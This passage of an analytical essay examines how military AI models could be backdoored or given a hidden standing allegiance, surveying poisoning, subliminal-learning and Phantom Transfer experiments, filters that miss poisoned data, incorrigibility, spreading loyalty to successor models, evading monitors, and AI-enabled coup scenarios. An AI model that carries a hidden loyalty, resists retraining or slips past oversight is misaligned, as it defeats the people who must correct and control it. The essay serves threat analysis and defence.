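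The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When the team trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Equations fitted to the fine-tuning results suggest that this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases as the dataset grows. The equation for the pretraining experiments does not include dataset size. The authors warn that other equations could fit the same results.

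This is worrying because it suggests that a large volume of training data may not protect a model. But the main payload Souly and colleagues tested was gibberish, which they chose because it is easy to measure in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. A second pretraining experiment made a model switch from English to German. Both behaviours are much simpler than recognising one side's vehicles and holding fire, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples could poison a language model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems.

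### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is literal, such as a fixed phrase or a painted mark. Someone has to get it in front of the model at the right moment, but a rare enough phrase seldom turns up by accident. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger could still activate a backdoor at high rates, and that in some models a single token of it was enough. When Souly and colleagues tried different phrases that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally, in one fine-tuned model 93% of the time. Perhaps a piece of the real phrase works better than a whole phrase that only looks like it. A plotter's codeword might therefore still work when garbled over the radio, but a fragment of it in an unrelated message might also activate the backdoor.

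A trigger can also depend on meaning, such as a topic or a situation. Events can then activate the backdoor without anyone sending a trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to react to particular places, network addresses and languages, and to a formal, bureaucratic style. The payloads included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. The backdoors activated in nearly 100% of tests with the cue and about 0% of tests without it.

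That precision depends on where the model is used. A formal style may be unusual in a test about everyday errands, but most people in a headquarters write that way, so the backdoor would activate constantly and somebody would soon notice. Common cues are also harder to train. *BadNL* (2020), an early study of models that sort text into categories, used a grammatical tense as the trigger. The more often the tense already appeared in ordinary sentences, the harder the backdoor was to implant. With one dataset, both the attack's success and the model's accuracy fell by about 10%, while with another the attack worked almost as well as before. An attacker who picks a cue because it looks natural gives up some reliability.

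The attacker also gives up control over timing. If the trigger is a curfew in the capital, a training exercise that simulates a curfew or a real one declared by the attacker's opponents could set off the backdoor months early. Experimenters have also used events that happen only after a model's release as triggers. An acceptance test will include such an event only if the testers invent it.

A third kind of trigger needs several conditions at once. If two cues each appear by chance in one message in 1,000, independently of each other, both will appear in about one in a million. In practice they may not be independent, since a place name and the name of the unit stationed there often occur in the same message. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs both a general sign of an American setting and a more specific cue that a developer's tests would not include, such as a company's name.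 Requiring both cues makes accidental discovery less likely, but the attack fails if either is missing or the model fails to detect it.

In the Back-Reveal experiment, which Matsuoka summarises, researchers trained agents to leak information from their memory when two or three specific words appeared together. The backdoor activated in more than 96% of cases on average, and wrongly in fewer than 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a system that handled 10,000 messages a day would misfire 30 times a day. A plotter who wanted to stay hidden for years would need a much lower rate, and researchers would need many more test messages to show that a backdoor had achieved it.

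### Whether a backdoor survives retraining

A military model trained on poisoned data is likely to go through more training afterward. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a backdoor would survive this, partly because they used very different kinds of later training.

Souly and colleagues weakened the German-switching backdoor by further training models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rate fell almost to zero. But these examples directly contradicted the payload, and a defender who doesn't know the payload could not choose them so well. Further pretraining on general clean text weakened the same backdoor only slowly. In another of their experiments, though, extended training on harmless examples almost eliminated a fine-tuned backdoor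 that had made the model comply with harmful requests.

The payload also seems to matter. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which a backdoor planted in pretraining that made the model produce gibberish survived later training, while backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that simple safety retraining can remove backdoors planted by several types of fine-tuning attack. One possible reason it describes is that a harmful request dominates the activity in the model's middle layers even when a short trigger accompanies it, so safety training on similar requests also overwrites the backdoor. If that is right, safety training would give less protection against a military backdoor whose triggered inputs look harmless, such as a routine convoy report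 that mentions a certain town.

Backdoors in agents have sometimes survived later fine-tuning. Matsuoka describes an experiment called BadAgent, in which models learned to download malicious software or buy a product the attacker had selected. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack generally still worked more than 90% of the time. Backdoors inserted by editing the weights directly can also survive fine-tuning, according to research cited by Huang and colleagues.

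Defenders can also retrain a model to remove a backdoor they haven't found. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor, known to the defender, on top of the first and then trained the model to ignore it. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived at least in part, or its trigger set off the new payload. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed almost all of the surviving original backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports similar success with three unknown backdoors in one model, and with a trigger split into two parts, whose success rate fell almost to zero.

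These results are promising, but the researchers who tested the defences had also built the backdoors. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, each type of trigger made the model output a recognisable phrase, which a real attacker would have no reason to include. The shared phrase may have helped the second backdoor displace the first. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity after its behaviour had returned to normal, so passing a behavioural test did not mean that the backdoor had been fully removed from the weights.

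None of these experiments reproduced the retraining a military model goes through, so the stage at which a backdoor enters may be a better guide to whether it will survive. A backdoor that enters through public text has to survive all the later training by the developer and the customer. One that enters during the armed force's own final round of fine-tuning may face no further training before the model goes into service. The developer's safety training can't remove this second kind of backdoor, because it took place before the backdoor entered.

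The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models could help remove backdoors. If each replacement comes from an independent training run, a backdoor in the old weights disappears with them. But if the armed force fine-tunes every new model on the same poisoned dataset, each round would plant the backdoor again. Replacing the model also doesn't remove hidden instructions that an agent stores outside its weights. In AgentPoison, another experiment that Matsuoka describes, researchers planted malicious records in the memory or reference documents of three agents, one of them for autonomous driving. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on average without any change to the weights. A new model connected to the same records could pick up the hidden instruction immediately.

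## How a standing allegiance would be trained

To train a standing allegiance, an attacker has to give the model a general tendency to help the principal. He can't do this by pairing a cue with a response, as he would for a triggered backdoor. So far, experiments have produced only parts of such a tendency.

### Knowledge and disposition

A planning model with a standing allegiance to a general would need to recognise references to him, even in a document that gives only his post or brigade. It would need to identify what helps him, which could be a promotion one year and ammunition the next. It would also need to tend to act on that information in situations unlike its training examples, and to hide all this from the staff who use it.

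A capable language model already has most of the knowledge it would need to serve a well-known principal. An ordinary model instructed to play an official who secretly works for a large political party can infer what the party wants and how a secret supporter would behave, because its pretraining text covered both. An obscure colonel would be harder to serve, since little public text mentions him, although a model connected to military files could look him up.

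To make a model disloyal, the attacker has to add a disposition to use this knowledge on the general's behalf without being instructed to. The knowledge alone doesn't create that disposition.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) studies the open version of this problem, in which an agent has no need to hide whom it serves. The agent should complete tasks for a known principal without revealing information that others could use against that principal, so it has to judge whose interests it represents and who may see what. Training made all the agents better at their tasks and less likely to leak. Control models given only capability training showed the opposite pattern, withholding information indiscriminately. Serving a principal therefore seems to take more than general skill, but training can produce at least a narrow form of this behavior.

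### The dispute over how much data it takes

In February 2026 Kwon, who led the position paper on secret loyalties, published an essay on how they differ from standard backdoor threats. It argues that a loyalty probably needs more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. A simple backdoor links one pattern to one output, and 250 documents were enough to create one in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A loyalty has to carry over to new situations, which resembles the general problem of giving a model any robust goal. If the attacker needs more data, there is more poisoned data for filters to detect.

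A reader disagreed strongly, arguing that models already learn from pretraining who the likely principals are and what they want. Pretraining text also contains many examples of advertisers, influencers and propagandists who push an agenda while appearing neutral. On this view, training only has to attach a familiar pattern of behaviour to a particular principal, which should take a fairly small amount of data. The reader pointed to experiments on weird generalisation, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts changes a model's behaviour far more widely than the facts would suggest. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as the name of his dog. The training data didn't name him, but the model took on his persona, and the experimenters could make the persona appear only when a user requested a particular format.

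Kwon accepted that the model's existing knowledge supplies most of its representation of the principal, but argued that the disposition is harder to instil than a link between a cue and a response. Imitating Hitler in conversation is very different from reasoning strategically about how to advance someone's interests. In Kwon's view, how much harder the disposition is to instil remained an open empirical question. Later the same month, Kwon argued that poisoning pretraining data probably makes a loyalty easier to install, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

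The Hitler experiment shows that a model can fill in a whole character from a few clues. The same research produced inductive backdoors, which Lamerton and Roger describe as emerging when a model generalises from training examples that are each harmless. A filter that judges examples one at a time could therefore pass them all. But Hitler is among the most written-about people in history, and the model displayed his persona openly, whereas a plotter would need a model that still seemed like an ordinary assistant.

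Filters can also catch this kind of data if they are given a description of the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model such a description and had it review the samples. It flagged all the poisoned samples in the Hitler dataset and only 0.07% of the clean ones. It also caught every poisoned sample in a second weird-generalisation dataset, about Israeli dishes, where a filter based on unusual word frequencies caught none. A real defender would seldom have such a full description.

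The most direct comparison supports Kwon. Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow loyalty that reached about 70% activation, while a fixed trigger trained under matched conditions reached about 100% with fewer than 1,000 samples. They attribute the loyalty's slower learning to the complexity of its payload. However, this is only one comparison, and it concerns a conditional loyalty with a limited range of actions.

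Other hidden dispositions have carried over to new situations to varying degrees. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes test models trained to hold a secret belief about the user's gender and act on it. In scenarios outside the training data, a model based on Qwen 3.5 behaved as intended in 60% of cases, and one based on the newer Qwen 3.6, which is the same size, did so in 78%. Models trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. Those questions were probably much closer to the training data than a constitutional crisis would be to training data made up of staff documents.

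This evidence suggests that giving a model a persona takes little data and that making it reliably favour someone under the right conditions takes more. It doesn't establish how much a strategic allegiance would need.

### Subliminal learning

Kwon's argument about filters depends on poisoned data being related to the principal. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a preference passes from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to that preference.

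The experiment uses two copies of the same model. The first, called the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the rest. The student has never seen the instruction, yet it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

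One of several competing explanations is that a list of numbers often has continuations that are almost equally likely, and the teacher's preference influences which one it picks. Over thousands of lists, learning to make the same choices pushes the student's weights towards the same preference.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training changed only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. Developers often use such adapters because they make fine-tuning cheaper.

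*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the effect was a by-product of these adapters, usually abbreviated as LoRA. Later results make that unlikely. Feng and colleagues found that other ways of constraining the training also strengthened the effect, and that full fine-tuning could produce it, though only with far more data. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) also produced the effect with full fine-tuning. They did this by adding the preference directly to the teacher's internal activity, a technique called steering, instead of giving the teacher an instruction.

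Nief and colleagues have stronger evidence for their claim that the effect is fragile. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a standing instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. Before this training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, with one size of adapter, 97.9% did when the tests used the same standing instruction, but only 0.9% did when they used Qwen's default one. The preference was supposed to be constant, but the standing instruction worked like a trigger. If an allegiance planted this way behaved similarly, it might disappear when an armed force deployed the model with its own instructions. A tester might also miss the allegiance by using different instructions from those in the field.

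### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning through numbers works best when teacher and student start from the same model, which makes it less useful to an attacker. Draganov and colleagues used ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers, and a preference passed from teacher to student even when the two models came from different developers.

The researchers used Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions for training assistants. They had the teacher model answer the instructions briefly while told to feel positive about a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). They then used about 100 search patterns per target to remove answers that referred to the target. A language model rated each remaining answer three times for hints of favour, and the researchers discarded the answer if any rating was above zero. Typical answers left in the British dataset include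 a temperature conversion and a three-word explanation of a software interface.

The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked them 50 versions of "Name your favourite...". Models trained on similar answers without the hidden preference almost never named the target. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, with the data treated in three ways. For comparison, the researchers removed a random tenth of the answers.

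| Treatment of the poisoned data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Filtered by a model told how the attack works | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Every answer paraphrased by another model | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same as the share of clean answers they flagged by mistake. One of the 11 defences Draganov and colleagues tried was a classifier trained on actual poisoned samples for these four targets, which no real defender would have. Using it on GPT-4.1 Mini's training data reduced the Stalin result to zero but left the other three between 34% and 56%.

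The attack is limited by the share of the fine-tuning data that the attacker controls. In the main experiments, the biased teacher wrote every answer in that data. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the proportion of poisoned samples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues had found that the number mattered rather than the proportion. An outsider who slipped a few hundred documents into a huge dataset would therefore probably achieve little with this method, but a contractor who supplied a whole fine-tuning set could achieve a good deal.

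The poison is also easier to detect than it first seemed. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether people could spot it, but according to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the answers keep subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. One answer that the informed filter removed from the British set, a message of sympathy for a dead pet, begins "Oh, love, how dreadful."

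The method is also unpredictable. GPT-4.1 failed as the teacher model for affection towards Stalin, possibly because its own training kept it from playing the part. Draganov and colleagues made a triggered version, in which models favoured Catholicism after a mention of Reagan, but the reverse pairing worked much worse.

### From liking a country to planning for it

A model can name the United Kingdom as its favourite country without acting to help it. To plan on the country's behalf, the model would have to notice that a fuel schedule affects British units, work out which version helps them, judge whether anyone would detect a change, and then change the schedule. None of the experiments on Phantom Transfer or subliminal learning measured anything like this.

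Even slightly more complicated ideas transfer badly. Morgulis and Hewitt found that ordinary subliminal learning failed to transfer statements that link several things, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Steering the teacher made the student more likely to produce such statements, but their probability stayed low. Morgulis and Hewitt also point out that when a misaligned teacher passes on its misalignment, the student becomes somewhat worse in general and does not acquire a specific goal.

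Blank and colleagues, whose work Morgulis and Hewitt summarise, offer a possible reason. They suggest that a student picks up an instruction subliminally only if a single constant push to the model's internal activity can imitate the instruction's effect. Such a push may be able to imitate affection for owls, but probably not an instruction to help one general only when it is useful and safe, because that requires the model to behave differently in different situations.

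A mere liking could still matter in military use. When Feng and colleagues asked their student models for something unrelated to animals, such as a short story, some mentioned the favoured animal anyway, including some that had failed to name it when asked directly. A model that ranks units for resupply might similarly show a constant bias towards one of them. But that is a guess, because the experiments counted words and did not ask the models to allocate anything.

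No experiment published by late 2026 is known to have produced the full disposition, where a model looks for openings by itself and chooses its own means. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says that proof-of-concept loyalties can already be trained into openly available models, which is true of narrow loyalties. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page advertising research placements, lists how broad such test models can be as an open question. Some researchers may also withhold details of how they build these models because the details would help attackers.

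### How an allegiance could give itself away

An attacker who achieved the full disposition might not be able to limit its effects to the behavior they intended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. For example, the models endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. The training data consisted only of code, but the models seem to have learned a more general lesson from it about how to behave.

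A military model could learn something its attacker did not intend in the same way. If the training examples show it softening reports of one general's misconduct, it might learn to favour him, to soften every report, or to deceive its users whenever it can. Staff who caught it lying about fuel stocks would have a reason to investigate, even if they had never suspected the general.

Lamerton and Roger saw a milder version of this. Their model trained without counterexamples showed the hidden behaviour in 22% of conversations where the required condition was absent, compared with 1.5% for the model of the same size trained with counterexamples. Other researchers have kept emergent misalignment narrow by penalising changes from the original model's behaviour. An insider who runs the training could use such controls, but someone who only contributes data to another organisation's training could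 not choose them.

If the attacker uses these controls to confine the allegiance closely to the training examples, the allegiance loses much of its advantage over a backdoor.

### Banerjee's three conditions

Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that a secret loyalty can do catastrophic harm only if loyalty, concealment and capability are all present. He expects all three conditions to be met within the next few years.

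The loyalty condition requires that the attacker can train the model to be loyal in the intended way. Banerjee thinks models already understand a principal's goals well enough, or soon will. The greater risk for the attacker is that the loyalty becomes broader than intended. A model trained to nudge conversations about Korea towards Kim Jong Un's views might end up supporting authoritarian governments in general. Banerjee sees little evidence that this will stop attackers, since the loyalties in Phantom Transfer and in Lamerton and Roger's experiments behaved as intended. This somewhat overstates the results, since the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiments stayed narrow only with counterexamples. In Phantom Transfer, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time, and the figure rose to 88% when related answers such as Christianity were included.

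Of the conditions, Banerjee is least sure about concealment. A human agent can think in private and talk to co-conspirators unobserved, but many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can monitor that text and deny them any private channel. Banerjee doubts that these measures would work against a much more intelligent model.

The third condition is that the model is capable enough to serve the principal and is deployed where it can do so. Banerjee thinks any one of three developments would suffice: AI that can do AI research by itself, superhuman persuasion, and real control over robots or other physical systems. He expects automated research first and thinks physical control may take a long time. A military plotter would mainly need physical control, so the danger of a coup by machines might arrive later than the dangers that concern Banerjee most, though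 it could come sooner if a country automated its forces early.

### Resisting later training

Banerjee also argues that the loyalty has to survive any later training. He imagines a year-long training run in which the attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month. The legitimate training in the last three months could remove it. To prevent this, the attacker would have to make the model incorrigible, meaning that it resists being changed, for instance by acting as its trainers want until training is over. The attacker can't count on avoiding the problem by planting the loyalty at the very end, because developers keep training their models after release.

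The retraining experiments on backdoors are only a rough guide to standing allegiances. Later training often leaves a backdoor intact because its trigger rarely appears in the training data. A standing allegiance could influence the model's answer to any task, so any training example that rewards even-handed behaviour might weaken it. An allegiance that appeared only when the stakes were high would be less exposed to this weakening, but training would also have reinforced it less.

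Incorrigibility would create problems for the principal too. If the general's plans change, or the model has misunderstood them, he may need to retrain it, and it might resist him as it resists everyone else. To avoid this, the attacker would have to train it to accept changes only from him and to recognise him reliably. Investigators could exploit that exception by impersonating the general. He would also have to trust that the training had worked, since a model with a different, hidden goal could act against him once he depended on it.

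### Passing the allegiance on

Even a loyalty that withstands retraining ends when the model is replaced. Forethought's research note therefore gives the example of a hidden goal to advance one person's interests and spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. In this scenario, AI systems take over almost all AI research at a company, a secretly loyal model tampers with the development of the next one, and eventually every advanced system the company builds shares the loyalty. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI research is automated and then direct an automated researcher to plant the loyalty.

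An attacker whose plan takes several years would need this, because the model he altered is unlikely to still be in service when he acts. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models makes this problem worse. An attacker who expected to act within months might manage with a single generation.

Defenders can take advantage of the attacker's need to pass the loyalty on to the next model. A disloyal model could favour its principal in many small ways during its daily work, but it can influence its successor only through a few places, such as the training data, the training code and the tests that decide whether a new model is released. Developers can restrict access to these and log every change. In the Forethought note, Davidson proposes a tamper-proof record of all training data and extra caution with data generated partway through a training run. Banerjee adds that a human attacker who used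 an automated researcher would have to tell it what to do in more or less plain language, so companies could monitor those conversations.

These defences have two weaknesses. A company may use AI to do the monitoring, and if the monitoring model shares the loyalty, it could let the tampering through. Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer also suggest that a preference can pass to a new model without any tampering. Developers increasingly use language models to write and select training data for other models, so a biased model might pass on its preference by doing that job, and the logs would record only authorised work. So far, though, only simple preferences have passed between models this way in experiments, and a preference for the general would not necessarily lead a successor to act secretly on his behalf.

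## What each would give a plotter who needs an automated force

Anyone who tries to seize power by force depends on the people who carry the weapons. Soldiers can refuse to arrest a minister or fire on a crowd, and officers with no strong view of the government still watch each other to see which side will win. Altered military AI could help a plotter with both problems. Machines might obey where soldiers would refuse, and a planning model could mislead officers about each other's intentions. Triggered backdoors and standing allegiances would help in different ways, and each would create new difficulties for the plotter.

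### Coups as coordination

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. War on the Rocks reports that he sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and that he rejects the two usual comparisons, to a battle and to a violent kind of election.

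Officers caught up in a coup can rarely tell how it is going, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that Singh models their problem with a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want different evenings out but would both rather go together than apart. A simpler version shows why expectations matter so much. Let q be an officer's estimate of the probability that the coup will succeed. Ending up on the winning side is worth 1 to him, ending up on the losing side is worth 0, and supporting the government is worth an extra g because he believes in it. Then:

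- value of joining the coup = q
- value of staying with the government = (1 − q) + g
- he joins if q > (1 + g) / 2

An officer with a mild attachment to the government, say g = 0.2, joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of succeeding. If g is 1 or more, he never joins. A plotter who can't change what officers believe in can still try to raise q.

Singh calls this "making a fact". According to Australian Outlook, successful plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected. This would explain why plotters so often try to seize the radio station first, and why coups are seldom bloody, since officers told Singh they would not sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. A broadcast works better than a private message because each officer knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*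 traces this part of the theory to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.

A coup can fail even when the plotters control the message. The Strategy Bridge points out that soldiers in Turkey took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a major newspaper in 2016, and their coup still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters spread enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. In terms of the formula, those mid-level officers had a high g, and no announcement would have won them over.

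Altering an AI model could therefore help a plotter either by producing armed units whose behaviour doesn't depend on q or by feeding false information to people whose behaviour does.

### Forethought's argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is mainly about the armed units. It argues that automation could remove the need for human cooperation altogether, in six steps:

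1. Anyone who seizes or holds power today needs many people to cooperate, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders restrains leaders.
2. AI that surpasses top human experts could control robots and drones that fully replace soldiers.
3. Armed forces will be cautious about this, but military competition or a crisis could push them to deploy such machines without adequate safeguards.
4. The machines could serve one person, either openly, because the command structure gives his orders too much weight, or secretly, because someone altered them.
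5. Tests may miss a secret loyalty, especially if the company that built the model has much stronger AI than the people checking it.
6. The plotter needs only part of the force, provided the rest does not intervene.

If every step holds, a single person could carry out a coup without any human support.

History supports the first step well. Forethought notes that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. That expectation is the coordination Singh describes, working here in the government's favour.

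The argument depends mostly on the second step, which describes a future force. Forethought wrote in 2025 that existing military AI only followed instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. The most obvious objection to the whole argument is that people still approve many of the actions that matter. If an operator has to confirm every strike, a disloyal model can only make suggestions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly says that monitoring a model in use could restrict a disloyal one to subtle, low-stakes actions.

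Requiring human approval protects less well against inaction, because nobody has to approve a vehicle's failure to move. Forethought observes that many ways of taking control of military AI could also stop it from opposing a coup, and a plotter who already has some human supporters may need nothing more.

The sixth step rests on cases such as Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out the coup of 1981. Forethought lists reasons why the rest of an army might stay out, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, a belief that the coup is popular, and confusion that lasts until it is too late. The ten soldiers in Ghana won because thousands of other people chose not to fight them, so such cases are little evidence of how many disloyal machines it would take to hold a country whose remaining soldiers were willing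 to resist. The cases were also all successful, whereas Singh's data show that coups from the lower ranks usually fail.

Soldiers might be more willing to resist machines than to resist other soldiers. Singh's interviewees were reluctant to start a firefight within their own army, and they would have less reason to hold back against a vehicle with no one in it. But gunfire will not frighten a machine. Nobody has seen how officers would behave in this situation.

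Mixed suppliers also limit how much of a force one alteration can reach. Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across AI companies because one attacker is unlikely to get inside all of them. If three companies each supply a third of an army's models, an alteration at one leaves two thirds of the machines free to intervene. Forethought recommends multiple suppliers for this reason, but warns that several contractors may build on the same company's AI, leaving the force with a single point of failure. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will eventually pull far ahead of the others, which would make real diversity hard to maintain. An even split across the whole army would also offer little protection if each garrison bought all its equipment from one supplier.

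A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can argue openly that their machines should obey him. One of Forethought's scenarios describes robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. If the robots obeyed him in such conflicts, he would not need to alter them secretly. An open loyalty also needs no conspirators among the engineers, and he can correct it by ordinary means if it goes wrong. For a leader in office, an open loyalty is probably the better choice unless a legislature or court has insisted on machines that refuse illegal orders.

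Hidden disloyalty is more useful to people outside the chain of command or too low in it to give the necessary orders. Forethought considers executives of leading AI companies the most likely principals, ahead of officials, senior employees and foreign states.

### Comparing what they offer

The table compares a triggered backdoor, a standing allegiance, and a combination of the two called a triggered allegiance, in which a codeword makes the model begin an open-ended pursuit of someone's interests. It describes how each would behave if the training had worked as intended. No published experiment has yet achieved this for a broad standing allegiance.

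| | Triggered backdoor | Triggered allegiance | Standing allegiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the moment | Whoever presents the cue, or chance | The same for the start, then the model | The model |
| Whether a signal must reach the units | Yes, unless they can detect the cue themselves | Yes, to start it | No, though a coup may still need an order |
| What someone gains by learning the codeword | The power to set off the fixed act | The power to start machines that serve the original principal | Nothing, as there is no codeword |
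| Response to unforeseen events | The same act, whether or not it helps | Adapts after the cue | Adapts |
| Use before a crisis | None | None | Can slant advice and reports |
| Exposure to discovery | Mainly when the cue appears | Mainly after the cue appears | Whenever it acts |
| If the principal dies | Still works for anyone with the codeword | Uncertain | Uncertain |

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a backdoor lets the attacker decide when the model acts. Timing is especially important in a coup because officers judge its chances by what they see. If a hundred vehicles change sides in the same minute, they look like a mutiny that is already winning. If they do so over a week, it looks like a fault, and the government has time to respond. A codeword can make them all switch at once, but a standing allegiance can do this only if the copies of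 the model independently reach the same conclusion or somebody gives them an order.

Forethought's scenarios rely on an order. In one, the head of a government AI project has made the army's drones and tanks secretly loyal to him, and combat robots surround the president's residence when he tells them to. He needs no secret phrase, but he needs a channel to the robots and a way for them to verify that the order is his. The advantage of a standing allegiance, that it needs no signal, therefore applies more to small favours than to seizing power.

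Getting a codeword to the machines may take accomplices. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a foreign intelligence service that uses its insiders at dozens or hundreds of companies and agencies to slip a codeword into the right files. A plotter in an armed force might need fewer accomplices, but any of them could back out or reveal the plot, so the plotter would still depend on a little of the human cooperation that the machines were supposed to replace.

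A backdoor that triggers one fixed act limits a plotter less if the act is useful in almost any crisis, as doing nothing is. The limit matters more when the machines have to choose, for instance between two columns of troops that both claim to support the government. Machines with a standing allegiance could make that choice, but they might make it badly. Singh attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt, which had widespread support, to the plotters' garbled message. Machines that each acted on their own reading of a principal's interests might send the rest of the army an equally garbled message.

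A standing allegiance helps a plotter most before the crisis. A planning or analysis model could favour him for years in ways that no single codeword could arrange, such as by playing down reports of his contacts with other officers or making a loyal commander's unit look unready. Banerjee and Aarne give the related examples of intelligence analysts whose software consistently underestimates an adversary and policymakers whose briefings favour an adversary's interests. People would still carry out every decision, without knowing that the model had influenced them.

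A model could also affect q directly. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would be what Singh calls "making a fact", done through the adviser instead of a radio station. A backdoor or a standing allegiance could produce the same result as the hack, and a backdoor with one fixed message might be enough. The effect would be weaker than a broadcast if each officer thought he alone had received the advice, and stronger if he knew everyone used the same system. Officers could still call each other, and Turkey's experience suggests that some would refuse to join regardless of what they heard.

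This early influence risks exposing the plot, because someone may notice that the model's reports are slanted. Banerjee expects a model with a secret loyalty to behave well for a long time and wait until it has enough leverage. But a model that behaves well does nothing for its principal in the meantime, so a plotter must choose between early influence and a lower risk of detection. A dormant backdoor doesn't involve this choice, because it gives the plotter no influence until it is triggered.

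If discovered, a codeword would not identify the person who planted it, but a pattern of favouritism would point towards its beneficiary. Banerjee sees this as a reason for optimism, since investigators who trace a loyalty to its author can stop him from trying again. But the beneficiary may not be the author. An enemy who wanted to ruin a general could plant a clumsy loyalty to him and wait for somebody to find it.

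What happens when the principal dies has received little attention, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. A codeword still works for anyone who knows it. If nobody does, the backdoor stays in the machines, and an accident could trigger it. A model with a standing allegiance might never learn that the principal was dead. If it did, it might stop, or transfer its support to his family, deputy or political heirs, depending on what it had actually learned to favour.

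The problem is harder if the principal changes sides. Suppose a general makes peace with the government and no longer wants a coup. If the model is loyal to him and follows his orders, he can call off the coup. If it pursues his interests as it understands them, it might treat the peace as a mistake or as something he agreed to under pressure. If the model has a backdoor instead, he could leave the codeword unused, although an accomplice might still use it.

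### One crisis, two alterations

In a hypothetical country, the army uses some automated combat vehicles and a planning model, but human soldiers still make up most of the force. Two years ago a defence minister arranged a hidden alteration, and now he is trying to take over the government. In one version of this scenario, a codeword makes the vehicles ignore all orders and stay where they are. In the other, the vehicles and the planning model have a standing allegiance to him.

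Early in the crisis, someone jams military communications. Vehicles with the backdoor never receive the codeword, so they go on obeying any commander who can still reach them. Vehicles with the standing allegiance need no codeword, but they can't determine whether the minister has begun, has won or is under arrest, which leaves them in much the same position as Singh's officers.

The vehicles may not need to watch each other as the officers would, because copies with the same weights and the same information will tend to make the same decision. But vehicles in different towns see different things, and identical copies can fail together. Suppose an alteration has a 90% chance of working in each of 100 vehicles. If the failures are independent, about 90 vehicles will do what the minister wants. If one shared cause, such as a new camera filter or an unexpected message format, decides the outcome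 for all of them, there is a 90% chance that all 100 will do so and a 10% chance that none will. The average is the same, but in the second case the minister risks a very public failure.

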